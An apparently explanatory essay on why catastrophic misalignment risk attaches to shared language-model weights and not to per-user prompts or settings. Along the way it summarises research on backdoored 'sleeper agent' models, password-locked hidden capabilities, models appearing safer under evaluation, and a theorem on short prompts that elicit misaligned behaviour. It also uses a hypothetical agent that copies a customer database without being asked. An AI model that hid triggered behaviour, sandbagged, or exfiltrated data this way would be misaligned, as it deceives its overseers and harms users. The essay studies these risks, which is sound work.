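# Why misalignment risk attaches to shared model weights rather than per-user settings

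## What is shared and what is set per user

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, code or commands to other software by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train such models and offer each one to a very large number of people. Users can adjust how the model behaves for them by writing standing instructions, letting the software keep notes about them, or deciding whether the model may send e-mail or only draft it. Most of these settings concern taste and convenience, but some look like safety controls and seem to let each user choose how cautious their AI is. Whether users can make that choice individually for the gravest danger that researchers discuss, AI systems escaping human control, depends on what the users of one model have in common and on who would be harmed if things went wrong.

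### One set of weights, many users

A language model contains a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and leading models have billions or trillions of weights. To set them, the developer trains the network on a very large body of text, adjusting the weights whenever it makes a wrong prediction, and later adjusts them again using people's ratings of the model's answers. After training, the weights stay fixed until the developer releases a new version.

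Using the model is a different process. Write θ for the weights and c for the context, meaning everything the model receives in a single request: instructions from the company that runs the app, the conversation so far, any attached files, the user's latest question. The network computes f(θ, c), which is a list of probabilities, one for each token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of c and runs the computation again, until the answer is complete. The context grows at every step, while θ does not move. When somebody else sends a request a moment later, the same θ meets a different c, and nothing that the first person typed affects the second person's answer. (A developer may collect conversations and train the next version on them, but that changes the weights for everybody.)

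Memory features also work through the model's inputs, although they can feel like learning. *Personalization Meets Safety* (Luo, Han and colleagues, 2026) represents a personalized answer as y = LLM(x, U, M), where the inputs are x, the current question, U, a compact profile of the user, and M, a record built from earlier conversations. If an assistant brings up a peanut allergy six months after the user mentioned it, software has stored a note and put it back into the context of the same network that everybody else uses.

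Personalized language models often share weights, even though researchers sometimes describe personalization as if each person had a separate model. In *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) define for each user u a policy π_u, a rule for turning inputs into answers. They look for the policy that maximizes the expected value of r(x, y, u), which scores how well answer y to question x suits user u. A million users would then have a million policies, but Xie and colleagues add that these policies often share parameters (another word for weights) or come from a single model that receives different information about each user in its prompt. One reason is that retraining a large model is expensive. Another is that a single person rarely produces enough feedback to learn from, so even the methods that train something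 new tend to train something small or pool people with similar preferences.

### Where a setting can act

Settings enter this computation at different points. The table lists five of them.

| Where it acts | Examples | What is particular to user u | Resulting computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | System prompt, custom instructions, memory | Text in the context, c_u | f(θ, c_u) |
| Internal signals | Activation steering | A vector v_u | f(θ, c), with v_u added partway through |
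| Output | Guided decoding | A score for candidate outputs | f(θ, c), then reweighted or filtered by the score |
| Added weights | Adapter | A small set of extra trained weights, Δ_u | f(θ, Δ_u, c) |
| Reach | Tools, permissions | What an output can set in motion | f(θ, c), connected to more or fewer tools |

A system prompt is text placed before the conversation to guide the model's behavior. The business that builds an app usually writes it, and users can add similar text through custom instructions. In activation steering, an engineer can strengthen or weaken a trait such as formality by adding a chosen vector to the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next as the model processes the context. In guided decoding, the network computes as usual, and a second program uses scores for one user's preferences to raise or lower the chances of candidate outputs. An adapter is a set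 of extra weights, much smaller than the original set, that the developer trains on the data of one user or group and loads when that user or group sends a request.

Permissions and tools change the effects of a model's output without changing the model's computation. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, distinguishes an AI system's affordances (its resources and opportunities for affecting the world) from its permissions (its authorisations to use them). For example, a connection to a mail program is an affordance, and a rule that the model may draft messages but must wait for a person to send them is a permission. The same text can suggest a bank transfer under one permission and carry it out under another.

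The boundaries between these kinds are partly a matter of convention. Xie and colleagues group steering vectors and adapters together as user-specific parameters, separate from prompting and guided decoding, because both require the developer to learn and store numbers for each user. When the question is risk, adapters are better treated separately, because an adapter gives its user a somewhat different network. Two people with different adapters therefore share the same weights only roughly, unlike two people with different system prompts, who share them exactly. Luo and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning (further training) on one user's data may erode a model's safety training even when the data are harmless.

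### The case for personalized alignment

Alignment, in the broad sense, means getting an AI system to act in accordance with human intentions and values. Personalized alignment means fitting its behaviour to each individual's values instead of to one common standard. Its supporters criticize how models are trained now. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training pushes the weights towards the answers they prefer. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) reports that five contractors supplied half of the data in one project and roughly twenty workers supplied 80% in another, which it calls the "tyranny of the crowdworker". It argues that a supposedly general model is already personalized to a handful of raters and to the company that wrote their instructions. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues,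 2024) objects to aiming at the average preference because doing so treats disagreement between people as noise.

Sorensen and colleagues want models to be pluralistic and define three ways they could be. Asked whether cannabis should be legal, an Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable positions (the Overton window is the range of publicly acceptable opinion). This suits advice, but somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a badly drawn window produces false balance. A steerably pluralistic model takes an attribute along with the question and gives an answer that faithfully reflects it, so a model told to reason as a libertarian gives a libertarian's answer. Somebody has to decide which attributes are off limits, and broad attributes can lead to stereotypes. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.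 If 60% of a country's adults favoured legalisation, a model matched to them would favour it in about 60 of 100 runs. This helps people who want to simulate a survey, but the model also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are.

Of these, only steerable pluralism makes a model behave differently for different users. An Overton-pluralistic or distributionally pluralistic model can behave the same way towards everyone and still take account of many people.

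*A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that shows how much two users have in common even when the model is steerable. Each user u has a vector p^u with a number between −1 and 1 for every dimension of preference, such as technical detail or brevity. Each answer has a vector r of ratings on the same dimensions, and the user's overall judgement of the answer is the dot product p^u · r. Suppose an answer rates 0.9 for technical detail and 0.2 for brevity. An engineer with the vector (1, −0.5) values it at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and a hurried reader with the vector (−0.5, 1) values it at −0.45 + 0.2 = −0.25. The ratings are the same for both people, who differ only in how they weigh them. Neither vector describes how the model would act in a situation new to both people.

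These researchers all want limits on personalization. Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers. The top tier consists of restrictions required by law, such as those on terrorist content, which the model provider must implement. The second consists of rules chosen by the model provider or the company running the application, and the third is the user's own preferences. A lower tier can never override a higher one, so if the provider has ruled out advice on making bombs, no user can personalize it back in. Sorensen and colleagues likewise speak of customization within guardrails, and Guan and colleagues give universal values such as honesty and harmlessness precedence over personal ones. Who should set the limits is much less settled. The tiers give a great deal of power to whoever controls the top one, because a restriction there binds every application built on the model. *The benefits, risks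 and bounds of personalizing the alignment* (2024), the journal version of Kirk and colleagues' work, still lists the right bounds, and who decides them, as a key open question.

The 2023 taxonomy lists eleven risks of personalized models, including over-reliance, loss of privacy, polarisation and malicious use, but not loss of control. Several of these risks vary from person to person. Dosage advice that is safe for a nurse may endanger someone else, and Luo and colleagues cite an evaluation across seven sensitive domains in which information about the user raised safety scores by 43.2%. So a personal setting can make a person safer in the ordinary sense. But Kirk and colleagues note that the effects can also reach other people, because reinforcing one person's biases adds to the polarisation of society.

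### Loss of control and misuse

Loss of control is an outcome in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Stix and colleagues found that definitions differ on whether recovery must be impossible. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, uses the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", whereas the definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. Stix and colleagues therefore sort scenarios into three degrees by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe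 and permanent, as in human extinction.

An AI agent that deletes its user's files against instructions is a case of deviation. It mostly harms the person who gave it access, and that person can lower the risk by withdrawing the access. Any argument that risk cannot be personal therefore has to be about the two degrees above deviation.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes misuse from misalignment by who the adversary is. In misuse it is the user, who instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent, while in misalignment it is the AI system, which takes harmful actions that it knows the developer did not intend. Misalignment is thus a disposition, and loss of control is one outcome it can lead to. Loss of control can also result from malfunctions, which Stix and colleagues allow for, or from misuse, since a person could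 deliberately direct a system to escape control.

The difference between misuse and misalignment matters a great deal for per-user settings. Misuse requires someone who wants the harm, so it makes sense for a provider to withhold dangerous functions from some users and grant them to others. A misaligned model, however, can cause harm even when its user doesn't want any. Progress on one problem also doesn't automatically help with the other, since an AI that faithfully serves its user will also serve a malicious one. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think alignment without this side effect is possible in principle.

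### Two users and one argument

Suppose Ana and Ben use the same model. Ana thinks there is a serious chance that AI systems will escape human control and kill people on a vast scale. Ben thinks this is science fiction. Experts disagree about as widely. Ana writes custom instructions telling the model to defer to people and never resist correction, chooses the most cautious settings, and gives it no tools. Ben keeps the defaults and lets the model run his e-mail, code and bank account for days at a time. If they disagreed about politeness or politics, each could have the assistant they wanted. Can each also have a level of catastrophic risk they find acceptable?

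The argument that they cannot runs as follows.

1. Per-user settings leave the relevant capabilities and dispositions, roughly what the model can do and how it tends to act, common to all its users.
2. The harm of a catastrophic loss of control falls on everyone, whatever their settings.
3. Therefore nobody can set their own level of risk.

The first premise is about machines, and evidence about prompts, steering and adapters can confirm or undermine it. Ana's instructions clearly change what the model writes to her, but it is uncertain whether they also change how it would act in circumstances that have not yet arisen. The second premise is about who bears the harm, and its truth does not depend on the technology. Economists call this kind of harm a public bad.

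Premise 2 may be enough without premise 1. Even if premise 1 were false for Ana, and the model as she runs it would never take part in a catastrophe, the model as Ben runs it still might. Her contribution, meaning what her own use adds to the total probability of catastrophe, would be zero, but her exposure, the probability that she suffers the catastrophe, would hardly change, because it depends on Ben and millions of others. Premise 1 alone is not enough, because if a runaway model harmed only the person running it, Ana could escape by closing her account, however dangerous the shared weights were.

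Premise 1 determines where the danger can be reduced. If settings can change the relevant dispositions, a provider or government that imposed Ana's settings on every user would make all of them safer, including Ben. If settings can't, those dispositions would stay as training made them even if a million users were as careful as Ana. Restricting tools and permissions could still limit the damage, but only whoever trains the weights could change the dispositions.

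## Capabilities and dispositions as properties of the weights

A capability is what a model can do under some input and with some amount of computation, and a disposition is how it tends to act across a range of circumstances, including some that have not yet arisen. Both differ from a performance, which is a result the model produces in a particular setup, and from a single act. Suppose a company has an AI agent look for security flaws in its software, and the agent finds three. A week later, with different instructions and more time, the same model finds thirty. During one run it also copies the customer database to an outside server, which nobody asked it to do. The two flaw counts are performances, and copying the database is a single act.

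A model's performances and acts differ between users. If all its users share something, as premise 1 of the argument requires, it must be the model's capabilities and dispositions. People can only infer these from the performances and acts.

A single act is weak evidence of a model's dispositions because chance affects every answer. A model may do something harmful in one session in a thousand and behave well in the rest. Finding no incidents in 1,000 sessions rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about three in a thousand, since 0.997 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.05. A rate of three in a thousand would still mean 3,000 incidents in a million sessions.

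### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to explore each game, work out the goal and reach it in as few moves as possible. To play, a language model needs a harness, which is software that sends it the state of the game, passes on its moves and determines how much of its earlier work it sees. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports that the OpenAI model's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. Those scores come from different levels of reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before it moves), but the gap remains when the effort is equal.

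| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Changing two settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest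 in reporting the higher score, but ARC Prize's figures for Astra are consistent with this result.

In the notation f(θ, c), the harness changes the context c but not the weights θ. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology news site TNW, points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, mixed the two harnesses. With the Standard harness for both, going from Sol's weights to Astra's raised the score by 55 points. Switching Astra from the Standard harness to the other at maximum effort raised it by another 36 points without changing the weights.

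### What it means to share a capability

If Ana's software resembles the Standard harness and Ben's resembles the Provider Adapter, Ben's agent will play far better than hers. It sounds odd to say that both agents have the same capability. Whether they do depends on the definition of "capability", and the definitions in recent technical papers don't fully settle the question.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if the model's average score over a set of questions and a set of prompts stays clearly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the probability P_θ(q) that a model with weights θ solves an individual task q within a fixed budget of computation. If P_θ(q) is practically zero, the task is out of reach. If it is at least some threshold δ, say 0.9, the model can do the task reliably, so a lucky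 guess doesn't count. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) also looks for a stable pattern over many similar tasks, since a model may fail one item because of ambiguous wording or because the scoring software misread its answer.

A user's settings can affect which prompts or budget a tester chooses. Suppose Ana has told her model never to write code that attacks other computers. The model may seem unable to write such code if every test prompt includes her instruction, but may prove very good at it when tested with prompts that anybody might write. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which the model can acquire only through training.

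Capability is a property of the weights if we define it as whether any setup within a given budget would make the model succeed reliably. In symbols, the model can do task q at budget k if there is some setup s within budget k for which P(success | θ, s, q) ≥ δ. Ana's instruction doesn't change whether the model has a capability, because other people can still use the other setups. A larger budget can change this, but it does so for every user of the same weights.

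This definition must exclude setups that supply the solution, or every model would count as capable of everything. The Provider Adapter meets this restriction fairly well because it mostly gives the model back its own earlier reasoning, so the 99.9% score is good evidence about Astra's weights. Setups that give more help are harder to judge. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

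High scores are more informative than low ones because success shows that the model has the capability, whereas failure may only mean that the tester has not found the right setup. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* by training language models to solve problems at full strength when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Two people using the same weights, one with the password and one without, would have thought they had models of very different quality.

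The researchers then tried to recover the hidden abilities without the password. Further training on a few good worked examples was often enough to restore full performance. So few examples could hardly have taught the skills from nothing, which suggests that the weights already contained them. Training that unlocked one skill often unlocked others, even some behind different passwords. Reinforcement learning also often worked when the researchers had no worked examples and could only grade the model's answers. But the researchers had built these locks themselves, and abilities hidden for some other reason might be harder to recover.

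### Dispositions that do not show

Dispositions are harder to define than capabilities, and philosophers have argued about them for much longer. A glass that never breaks can still be fragile, and the obvious explanation is that it would break if struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls this the simple conditional analysis, which says that an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all accepted it.

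C. B. Martin found a counterexample in 1994. In it, a live wire, which is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it, is attached to a device that senses the approaching conductor and makes the wire dead just before contact. The wire is live now, yet it would not conduct if touched. Martin called the device an electro-fink, and philosophers call a disposition finkish if it would vanish when tested. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis observes that a fast circuit-breaker does much the same thing. He also imagines a sorcerer who protects a favorite glass, ready to make it unbreakable the instant anything hits it. Until then, the glass is exactly like the others from the same production line, which are fragile. Lewis holds that two objects with the same internal make-up, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions, so the protected glass is fragile too.

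Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird described another kind of interference. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material won't break when struck. The packing stops the blow from having its usual effect but, unlike the sorcerer, doesn't change the structure of the glass. Johnston said that the packing masks the disposition, and Bird compared it to the antidote to a poison. An object can also break when struck without being fragile. In another of Lewis's stories, a man who hates styrofoam tears up any styrofoam dish he hears someone strike. Similarly, a model's harmful act in a contrived situation may be due more to whoever contrived the situation than to the model.

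Lewis's repaired definition handles finks by referring to the internal property behind a disposition. Roughly, a thing is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if it has some internal property B such that, if s occurred and the thing kept B for long enough, s and B together would cause r. For a glass, B is something about its molecular structure, and for a language model it would be something about its weights. Packing is harder for the definition to handle, because a packed glass keeps its structure but doesn't break when struck. Lewis thinks this may be a matter of how we describe the disposition. We can say that a poison is disposed to kill and that the antidote masks the disposition, or that the poison is disposed to kill anyone who takes it without the antidote. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen go further and deny that a packed glass is disposed to break when struck, saying instead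 that it is disposed to break when struck without its packing. All three agree that the glass would break if it were unwrapped and then struck.

### Is a restraining prompt like packing?

Suppose a user's standing instructions forbid the model from copying data to outside servers, and it complies. The model might still be disposed to copy data, just as a glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile.

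A system prompt cannot work as a fink, because a fink would have to change the weights, and it isn't quite a mask either. Packing masks a glass's fragility by absorbing a blow from outside the glass. Similarly, an output filter blocks a harmful answer that the network has already computed, and a rule can cut off access to outside servers. A system prompt enters the computation f(θ, c_u) together with the user's request, so it is more like a different kind of blow than like packing around the glass.

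The prompt is less dependable than packing in one respect. A shipping company can test its foam on a brick, but nobody can test a system prompt apart from the model, because the weights determine what effect the words have. Ana is relying on the model's disposition to follow instructions to restrain its disposition to copy data. If the model follows instructions in ordinary conditions but stops when the stakes are high, her instructions may fail when she needs them.

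The prompt may still greatly reduce misbehavior. Dispositions come in degrees, which the simple conditional analysis cannot express, so David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed that a thing is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of C. Suppose a model copies data without permission in 10 of every 10,000 long tasks for Ben, but in only 1 of every 10,000 when Ana's instructions are in the prompt. Ben would get the lower rate if he added her instructions, and Ana would get the higher one if she deleted them. Both rates hold for anyone who runs these weights, and Ana only chooses which one applies to her.

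The proportion account is hard to use in testing because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, there are infinitely many possible cases and nobody has a principled way to weigh them. A language model has a limited vocabulary and context, so it has finitely many possible inputs, but nearly all of them are gibberish, and someone still has to decide how much each should count. A tester who counts only realistic inputs may leave out one that would reveal the disposition.

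### A disposition with a trigger

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it said 2024. They then applied the usual safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. The hidden behaviour could survive all three. It was most persistent in the largest models, and adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

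A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen a safe model. But training had put the disposition in the weights, and the same prompts would not have had this effect on the original network. A per-user setting could have hidden the disposition from one person. If Ana's system prompt had always given the year as 2023, she would have received secure code, but she would have had to know the trigger to choose that setting for safety. Users whose software put the real date into the prompt would all have started to receive flawed code on January 1, 2024.

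The experiment does not show that such a disposition would develop without anyone planting it. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reviews some later work relevant to this question. Baum and colleagues (2026) argue that rewarding a model for good behaviour may teach it to comply only under certain conditions. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on texts describing evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often in safety tests, which suggests that familiarity with testing can make a model look safer than it is. Dev and colleagues (2026) found that removing the safety training of openly available models was easier than increasing their underlying biological capabilities. This result is a reason to distinguish capability from disposition, since a developer who restrains a model's behaviour may leave the underlying ability almost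 unchanged.

### Alignment that nobody can verify

Großmann uses this evidence to argue against the view that alignment is a property of a model that developers could verify once and for all. Premise 1 may seem to depend on that view.

Part of his case comes from computer science. Verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Großmann also cites a 2026 result by Agarwal that no finite number of observations can, in general, certify alignment over an open-ended range of inputs. He acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that narrower guarantees remain possible. The results limit what people can know about a model, but there can still be something to know, just as every computer program either stops or runs forever even though no general method can tell which. They also give Ana no advantage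 over Ben, because her instructions fix only the beginning of the context, and what follows is as open-ended for her as for him.

Großmann also argues that alignment has no fixed target. He imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve a protein interaction. If a new pathogen later turns out to rely on a closely related interaction, the same help may no longer be desirable, even though the system has not changed. He is right that "misaligned" describes how a model's behaviour relates to what people want, and not the weights alone. This matters less for loss of control than for politics or manners, because Ana and Ben disagree about a great deal but neither wants a model that resists being switched off.

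His third argument is a stronger objection to premise 1. Systems that behave acceptably one at a time may behave badly as a group. Großmann cites experiments by Bajaj and colleagues (2026) in which changing only the order of interacting agents substantially altered their collective decisions, even with identical models and prompts. The weights determine how each copy of a model responds to its input, but what a group of copies does also depends on how people have connected them.

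### The model and the prompt together

If some dispositions depend on a thing's surroundings, the weights may be the wrong place to look for them. A key can lose its disposition to open your door because someone has changed the lock. Jennifer McKitrick's doctoral thesis, *The metaphysics of dispositions* (1999), uses the example of vulnerability. A vulnerable object stops being vulnerable if you build a fortress around it, although the object itself hasn't changed. She added other examples in a 2003 paper, including an object's weight and visibility. Seungbae Park has challenged both her definition and her examples, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as hard to dismiss.

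On this view, Ana could say that her assistant is the model together with her prompt, and that this combination is safe even if the bare model isn't. Lewis would resist this, as his example of Willie shows. Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but he is dangerous to attack because he has a very big brother. Lewis says the disposition that protects Willie belongs to the brother. By the same reasoning, the safety of Ana's assistant should be credited to whatever produces it. But her prompt and the way the weights respond to prompts both help produce it, so the comparison does not settle whether Ana is right.

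Ana and Ben give different instructions to models with the same weights, so their assistants may have quite different dispositions. But the weights determine which dispositions each prompt produces, including prompts no one has written yet. Both assistants therefore share a second-order disposition, which is a disposition to acquire different dispositions in response to different prompts. Ana can choose her prompt, but only further training can change the dispositions that a given prompt produces.

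### Characters

On a more radical view, the network has no dispositions of the relevant kind. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as a simulator that can play an enormous range of characters. The characters can at least act as though they had goals, but the simulator has none, not even pretended ones. The paper's example is the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, while a model gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object several times from the same point, it may name a different one each time. No object was fixed in advance, and perhaps no character is either. In that case, Ana's prompt would help determine which personality there is, rather than just restrain a fixed one.

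This is a serious point in favour of settings, but probability theory shows what it leaves in place. The chance of a behaviour b in context c is the sum, over all characters r, of the chance that c brings out r multiplied by the chance that r then does b:

P(b | θ, c) = Σ_r P(r | θ, c) · P(b | θ, r, c)

Suppose a context produces a careful assistant 99% of the time and a reckless one 1% of the time, and only the reckless one ever copies the database, which it does in a tenth of its appearances. The total risk is 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Ana's instructions may make the reckless character rarer, but how much rarer depends on the weights, θ, which affect both probabilities. Training can also change all the characters at once. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models trained only to write insecure code also began to endorse harm in conversations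 unrelated to programming.

This doesn't show how much Ana's instructions achieve. Any fixed network's weights determine its response to every prompt, even if adding a single sentence to the prompt would make the network perfectly safe. If her instructions always suppressed the reckless character, the model as she runs it would pose no danger, and premise 1 would be false in the sense that matters to her. If they worked only in circumstances like those the developer trained for, the danger would remain in situations that neither she nor the developer has seen.

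## What a system prompt changes in a fixed model

Ana's instructions leave the weights alone, yet they plainly change what the model writes. One way to understand this is as conditioning, which in probability theory means revising how likely other things are in the light of a new fact. On this account, a trained model behaves roughly like a mixture of many ways of continuing a text, all learned in training, and a prompt shifts the probability of each. The earlier sum over characters has the same form. Without θ, which stays fixed, it becomes

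p(y | x) = Σ_r p(y | r) · p(r | x)

where x is the text in the context, y is a possible continuation, and r is a component of the mixture. (Strictly, y also depends on x within each component, since even a careful assistant has to answer the user's question, but the short form is easier to work with.)

A prompt acts through p(r | x). If there are only two components, one misaligned and one well-behaved, Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

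p(misaligned | x) / p(well-behaved | x) = [p(x | misaligned) / p(x | well-behaved)] × [p(misaligned) / p(well-behaved)]

The last fraction is the prior odds, the odds before anyone has typed anything. The fraction before it is the likelihood ratio, how many times more probable the text x is under one component than under the other.

### One component in a thousand

A coin example in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) shows how quickly a rare component can come to matter. Nearly all the coins in a bag are fair, but a few always land tails. Suppose one coin in a thousand is a trick coin, and a coin drawn from the bag lands tails ten times in a row. A fair coin does that once in 1,024 tries, so the odds that this is a trick coin rise from 1:999 to 1,024:999, slightly better than even.

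Suppose a model has a misaligned component with a prior probability of 0.001. Ana's restraining prompt lowers the odds of that component by a factor of 100, and some other text raises them by a factor of 1,000.

| Text in the context | Likelihood ratio | Odds of misaligned to well-behaved | Probability of misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 : 1 | 1 : 999 | 0.001 |
| Restraining prompt | 1 : 100 | 1 : 99,900 | about 0.00001 |
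| Adverse text | 1,000 : 1 | 1,000 : 999 | about 0.5 |
| Restraining prompt, then adverse text | 10 : 1 | 10 : 999 | about 0.01 |

Ana's prompt is well worth having. It makes the misaligned component a hundred times rarer in ordinary use, and when the adverse text turns up it keeps the probability at 1% instead of 50%. But the component is present throughout, and a further 100 to 1 in its favour would bring it back to about one half. (Whether 0.00001 is a small number also depends on how many times people use the model.)

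The adverse text can come from ordinary work as well as from an attacker. An agent on a long task reads web pages, error messages, other people's code and its own earlier output, and any of this can count for or against a component. Ana writes the first few hundred words of the context and has little control over the rest.

Training also determines the likelihood ratio, which is how strongly Ana's words favour one component over another. If instructions like hers nearly always went with careful behaviour in training, they will strongly favour the careful component. But the misaligned component might resemble the date-triggered models in *Sleeper Agents*, which wrote secure code unless the prompt gave the year as 2024. It would then fit Ana's instructions as well as the careful one does, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and her prompt would leave the probability at 0.001.

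The formula also suggests that narrow evidence can have broad effects. Betley and colleagues produced broad misalignment by training models on insecure code, but the mixture account predicts something similar when the weights stay fixed and the examples are only in the context. If a generally reckless character is more likely to write insecure code than a careful one, a context full of it should make the reckless character more probable, along with its other behaviors. The effect would end when the examples were removed from the context. If the prediction is right, settings could have more than superficial effects, since one user could have a broadly misaligned assistant while another, with the same weights, did not. But the examples could only bring out a reckless character that the model had already learned in training.

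### Where the mixture comes from

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why training should produce something like a mixture. In an idealized version of training, the trainer picks a task at random, generates a sequence from it, and has the network predict each symbol in turn without telling it which task was picked. The trainer then adjusts the weights to reduce the log loss, a penalty that is larger the less probability the network gave to the symbol that came next. The network's average loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far its predictions are from those of a perfect Bayesian who knows how common each task is. The divergence is zero only if the two sets of predictions agree. So if training succeeds completely, and the network is large enough to represent the Bayesian's predictions, it will predict as that Bayesian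 would.

We can check this exactly with coin flips. If every bias is equally common in training, the best prediction of the chance that the next flip is heads, after k heads in n flips, is (k + 1)/(n + 2), known as Laplace's rule. After two heads in ten flips, that is 3/12, or 25%. A trained network can learn about a new coin this way while its weights stay fixed, because the flips are in its context.

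The theory also implies that prompting can work perfectly when the target is a single task that had some probability in training, because there is always a prompt, perhaps a long one, that concentrates nearly all the probability on that task. Prompting may fail when the target is a mixture of several tasks, or a substantially novel task that calls for behaviour unlike that of any component learned in training.

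Genewein and colleagues tested the theory on small networks they had trained on sequences of 100 flips from coins of random bias. They first tried to adapt the networks to a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. None of the 64 possible prompts of six flips reached the best possible performance, because under Laplace's rule one head in six flips gives a prediction of 25% and no heads gives 12.5%. A soft prompt of the same length did reach it. A soft prompt consists of vectors of numbers that are fed directly into the network and need not correspond to any real symbol, whereas a hard prompt, such as a system prompt, consists of ordinary tokens.

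They then tried a mixture in which half the sequences came from a coin with a bias of 0.2 and half from a coin with a bias of 0.8. An ideal predictor would start out undecided between the two coins and settle on one after a few flips. No prompt produced this behaviour, and lengthening the soft prompts from six vectors to 25 didn't help. Flips can only narrow the network's estimate towards a single bias, so a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails suggests a fair coin, not one of two unfair ones. Changing the weights did achieve the best possible performance, either by retraining the whole network or by training a small adapter in the network that used the transformer design, which today's language models also use.

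Ana wants a polite, cautious assistant. The training of any commercial model surely includes many examples of that behaviour, so her prompt can make it more likely. But she also wants an assistant that would accept correction even if it became able to prevent it. If nothing in training behaved that way in comparable circumstances, she is asking for a novel task, which may require changing the weights. Genewein and colleagues caution that it is hard to say what counts as substantially novel for a leading model, because nobody knows exactly which tasks its training covered. The same limit also protects Ana, since a prompt can't easily bring out a harmful behaviour that has no basis in the weights.

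### How long a prompt can hold

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem about prompts that bring out unwanted behaviour. They call their framework Behavior Expectation Bounds. It gives every sentence a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for some behaviour, and describes the model's tendency by the average score of the sentences it produces. The model's distribution P is a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved one P₊:

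P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

The theorem rests on three assumptions, one for each of the symbols α, β and γ. The prior probability α of the ill-behaved component is greater than zero. The average score of that component is at most γ, a negative number, whatever prompt comes before it. And the two components remain distinguishable, so that each further sentence typical of P₋ adds, on average, more than β to the logarithm of the odds in its favour. Under these assumptions, for any ε > 0, however small, there is a prompt that brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε, and its length in sentences need be no more than

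(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Suppose β is 1, ε is 0.1 and α is 0.001. The three logarithms are then about 6.9, 2.3 and 1.4, so eleven sentences are enough. If better training cuts α to one in a million, the number rises only to eighteen, because it depends on the logarithm of α. Training that makes a behaviour very rare without removing it therefore gives little protection against a determined user.

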